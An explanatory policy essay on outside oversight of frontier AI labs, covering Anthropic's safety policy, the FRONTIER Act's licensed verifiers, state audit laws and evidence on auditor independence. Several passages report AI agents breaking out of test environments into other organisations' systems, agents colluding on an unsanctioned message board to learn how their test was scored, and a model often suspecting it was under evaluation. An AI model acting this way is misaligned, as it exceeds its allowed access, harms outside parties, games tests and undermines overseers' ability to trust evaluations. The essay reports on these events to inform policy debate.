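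The announcement should lead to more outside review, since Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes at least one disinterested reviewer for its Risk Reports. But the clause requiring review refers to models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the same week that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, but together they allow Anthropic to argue that its next report doesn't need a reviewer.

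Anthropic has also gone beyond the policy. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and to have them verify safety practices and report incidents. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun.

### The delay of November 2026

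In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and the RSP doesn't seem to have required it. The latest version of the RSP appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July, which leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it sees fit.

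The delay of about six weeks shows that Anthropic cared about more than speed, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept a long and costly pause. Version 2.2 at least told outsiders in writing when Anthropic had to stop and what it had to finish before continuing, whereas in November the company decided both for itself.

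## The FRONTIER Act: licensed outside verifiers and the doubts about them

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found break-ins at three outside companies that it had missed months earlier. Its models had got in after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

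Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argued that the public knew about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. If either company had kept quiet, they wrote, no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. They recommended that the government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess the labs. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs.

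Their argument fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Hugging Face's security team had spotted the attack on its own systems and could have gone public whatever OpenAI did. But nobody seems to have detected the Anthropic break-ins until the company went looking, and they might well have stayed secret if it had then said nothing. California's duty to report critical safety incidents doesn't solve this, because a lab can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

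METR's investigation of the OpenAI case, published in August, gives some idea of what an outsider can add. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, whereas Freedman and Hadfield had written that the models wanted the answers. METR's conclusion suggests that securing the answers would not have removed the agents' motive. However, METR still depends on the labs' cooperation for such work.

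### What the bill would require

Six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's escape from a test environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The sponsors had already spent seven weeks revising an earlier draft, so the bill was not a reaction to the escape.

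The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would create two outside reviews, one of compliance and one of adequacy. Illinois enacted its own compliance audit law, SB 315, in the same month.

| | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Illinois SB 315 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
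| Companies covered | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Main question | Did the lab follow its framework? | Is the framework, as the lab applies it, good enough? | Did the lab meet the law's framework requirements? |
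| Reviewer | A competent third party | A federally licensed IVO | An independent third party |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Latest start for existing labs | One year after enactment | One year after an IVO with capacity gets a licence | January 2028 |

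An IVO would have to decide whether a lab had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Its definition of a catastrophe is close to the one in California's SB 53. The bill sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so it could allow a model that promised great medical advances to carry more risk than one that wrote advertisements. Somebody has to estimate those benefits, and the lab will usually know the most about them and have the strongest reason to be optimistic.

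The IVO would get unredacted documents and access to staff and systems, and its assessment would also cover models that only the lab's employees use. That would have been useful in both July cases, where the trouble began in testing. The lab could impose security rules if it tailored them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. The government and the lab would receive the report at the same time, so the lab couldn't ask for a more favorable draft before officials saw it. The lab would publish a redacted copy, and officials could challenge the redactions.

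A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would submit their proposed methods and show that they were independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the lab had ignored its advice. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the approach because verifiers can change their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards.

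### What happens after a bad report

The bill gives an IVO no power to block a release. After a critical report, the lab would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do about the recommended fixes. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. A lab could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, withholding access, or failing to respond. But the bill sets no explicit fine for a lab that responds on time and rejects the recommendations.

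If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. The bill would also make this process the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

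That leaves a wide gap between advice and an emergency order. Fathom, which says it developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that such systems let companies carry on until somebody proves a particular model dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it safe. The FRONTIER Act is open to that objection. An IVO has to say whether protection is adequate, but a lab could keep selling a model after the IVO found its protection inadequate, and the secretary would bear the burden of proof in a hearing on an emergency order.

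### Illinois, California and the states' powers

The Illinois audit is narrower. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law requires an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, so the auditor needn't judge whether those frameworks are adequate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other, and that the lab must publish a high-level summary within 30 days. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor gets unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

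New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators quietly removed it after months of heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. California has chosen a voluntary system. Senator McNerney's office says SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, sets up IVOs to assess AI systems. Fathom sponsored the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

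The FRONTIER Act could displace much of this. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive, but the ban on enforcement suggests that Congress would be overriding them. The Act has no clause that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin. The first compulsory IVO assessment might come eighteen months or more after enactment, since the department has 180 days to write its licensing rules and labs then have up to a year from the first suitable licence.

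The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, raised this problem in *What They're Saying*, a collection of supportive comments published by Lori Trahan's office. AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but asked that state laws stay in force until their replacements were ready.

Congress has been slow to act on AI bills. As of 9 September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed only the bill's referral to two House committees. A week later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have passed either chamber since.

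### A fuller design

In January 2026, six months before the bill, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with outside standards. They would look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, the security of the company's secrets and wider social harms, whereas the FRONTIER Act deals only with catastrophes.

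The paper sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access and look at the company more broadly. At the fourth, they would check continuously and could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. They thought the top two were not yet feasible. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have access suited to the second level or above, but the public could not tell from a licence alone how many of a lab's claims the IVO had been able to check for itself.

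Not everyone thinks one organisation should both produce the evidence and analyse it. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar papers for merging the two tasks. A specialist who tries to break into a lab's network needs different skills from someone who weighs the whole case for releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract the specialist work, but the IVO would remain responsible for the result. Much of the IVO's evidence would still come from the lab.

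### What the labs want

OpenAI now accepts much of the critics' case. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that labs "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He called for mandatory federal requirements and independent assessment, backed SB 315 and SB 813, and said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities. Six days later, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including outside audits. CBS described this as the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of that kind.

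Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body. Freedman and Hadfield prefer verifiers outside the labs to an industry-run body. If the labs controlled such a body, it would have the same flaw as the press regulator that Leveson rejected, though common standards could still help an independent verifier. Lehane also wants industry standards but says they should complement the law and not replace it.

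Another part of the industry, the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, has objected to the Illinois audit because no standard method or accredited profession exists to carry it out, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's blog. Freedman and Hadfield reply that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that steady demand would attract more. They hope insurers will eventually use the verifiers' findings to price AI risks. Both sides could be right, since Illinois has left more than a year for the market to grow. But a shortage of good people would hurt the federal scheme more than the Illinois one, because adequacy is harder to judge than compliance.

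The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, favours outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). That wording leaves labs free to refuse. They have a legitimate worry about sharing data, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the lab's safeguards. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) drew on 39 experts, some from labs, to match types of access to their risks and suggest protections. Many checks can take place on the lab's premises, so the risk of theft is a better argument for tight security than for keeping verifiers out.

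### Who would pay the verifier

The FRONTIER Act says that a lab must "retain" an IVO. It doesn't say who pays, but the natural reading is that the lab picks and pays its verifier. For the simpler compliance audit, the Act bans financial interests between the lab and the auditor, as well as payment that depends on the result. The IVO section contains no such bans and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulation. The Act also gives IVOs immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the job without some protection, but this immunity means that a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence.

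Freedman and Hadfield compare IVOs to financial auditors, whom companies also pay. Fathom thinks competition among verifiers will improve their methods. Competition might also help a lab find a lenient verifier. Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before anyone found out.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had engineers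 repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because their operators expected honest reports.

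The result is a strong argument against letting labs choose and pay their verifiers, and Congress could copy the central pool fairly easily. Random assignment would do less when there are only a few labs and perhaps a few qualified IVOs, who would all know one another. Repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which could work for a test of hacking ability. But no instrument shows whether a safety framework is adequate, so that judgment can't be rechecked the way an engineer can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish how much central payment would achieve by itself.

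Some evaluators already depend on the labs. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Developers funded some of the outside evaluators whose work they used, and most of the remaining money came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

Other critics object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have long funded work on AI catastrophe. They suspect these evaluators of exaggerating the danger. Such a bias would at least run against the labs' commercial interest, but the labs have ties to the movement too. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder associated with the movement. The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs disclose their funding sources, but it requires independence only from the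 AI industry.

### Whether the tests can keep up

An honest verifier can still be wrong. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The FRONTIER Act would help with that, but it would do less to improve the tests themselves. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. Evaluators learn little that way about an agent that works for hours with software tools, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did.

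Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that it behaved better as a result, but if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, a good result could mislead a government institute or an IVO as easily as the lab. Verifiers could partly avoid this problem by examining records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, which the FRONTIER Act would entitle them to see.

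### Whether labs act on what outsiders find

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 public reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the labs' own frameworks.

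The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study counted a company as responding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed that measure to the finding. A lab that quietly fixed the problem would count as unresponsive, so the figures don't mean that labs ignored 86% of serious warnings. A lab may have good reason to be quiet if the details would help an attacker. The study is much better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether labs act on warnings.

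The Belfer Center study recommends formal duties to respond to findings and fix problems, with follow-up checks like those in other regulated industries. The FRONTIER Act would impose the first of these duties on the largest labs by requiring them to answer an IVO's recommendations in writing. They would have to send those answers to the IVO and the government, but not to publish them. The public would get a redacted copy of the IVO's report but might not learn what the lab did about it.
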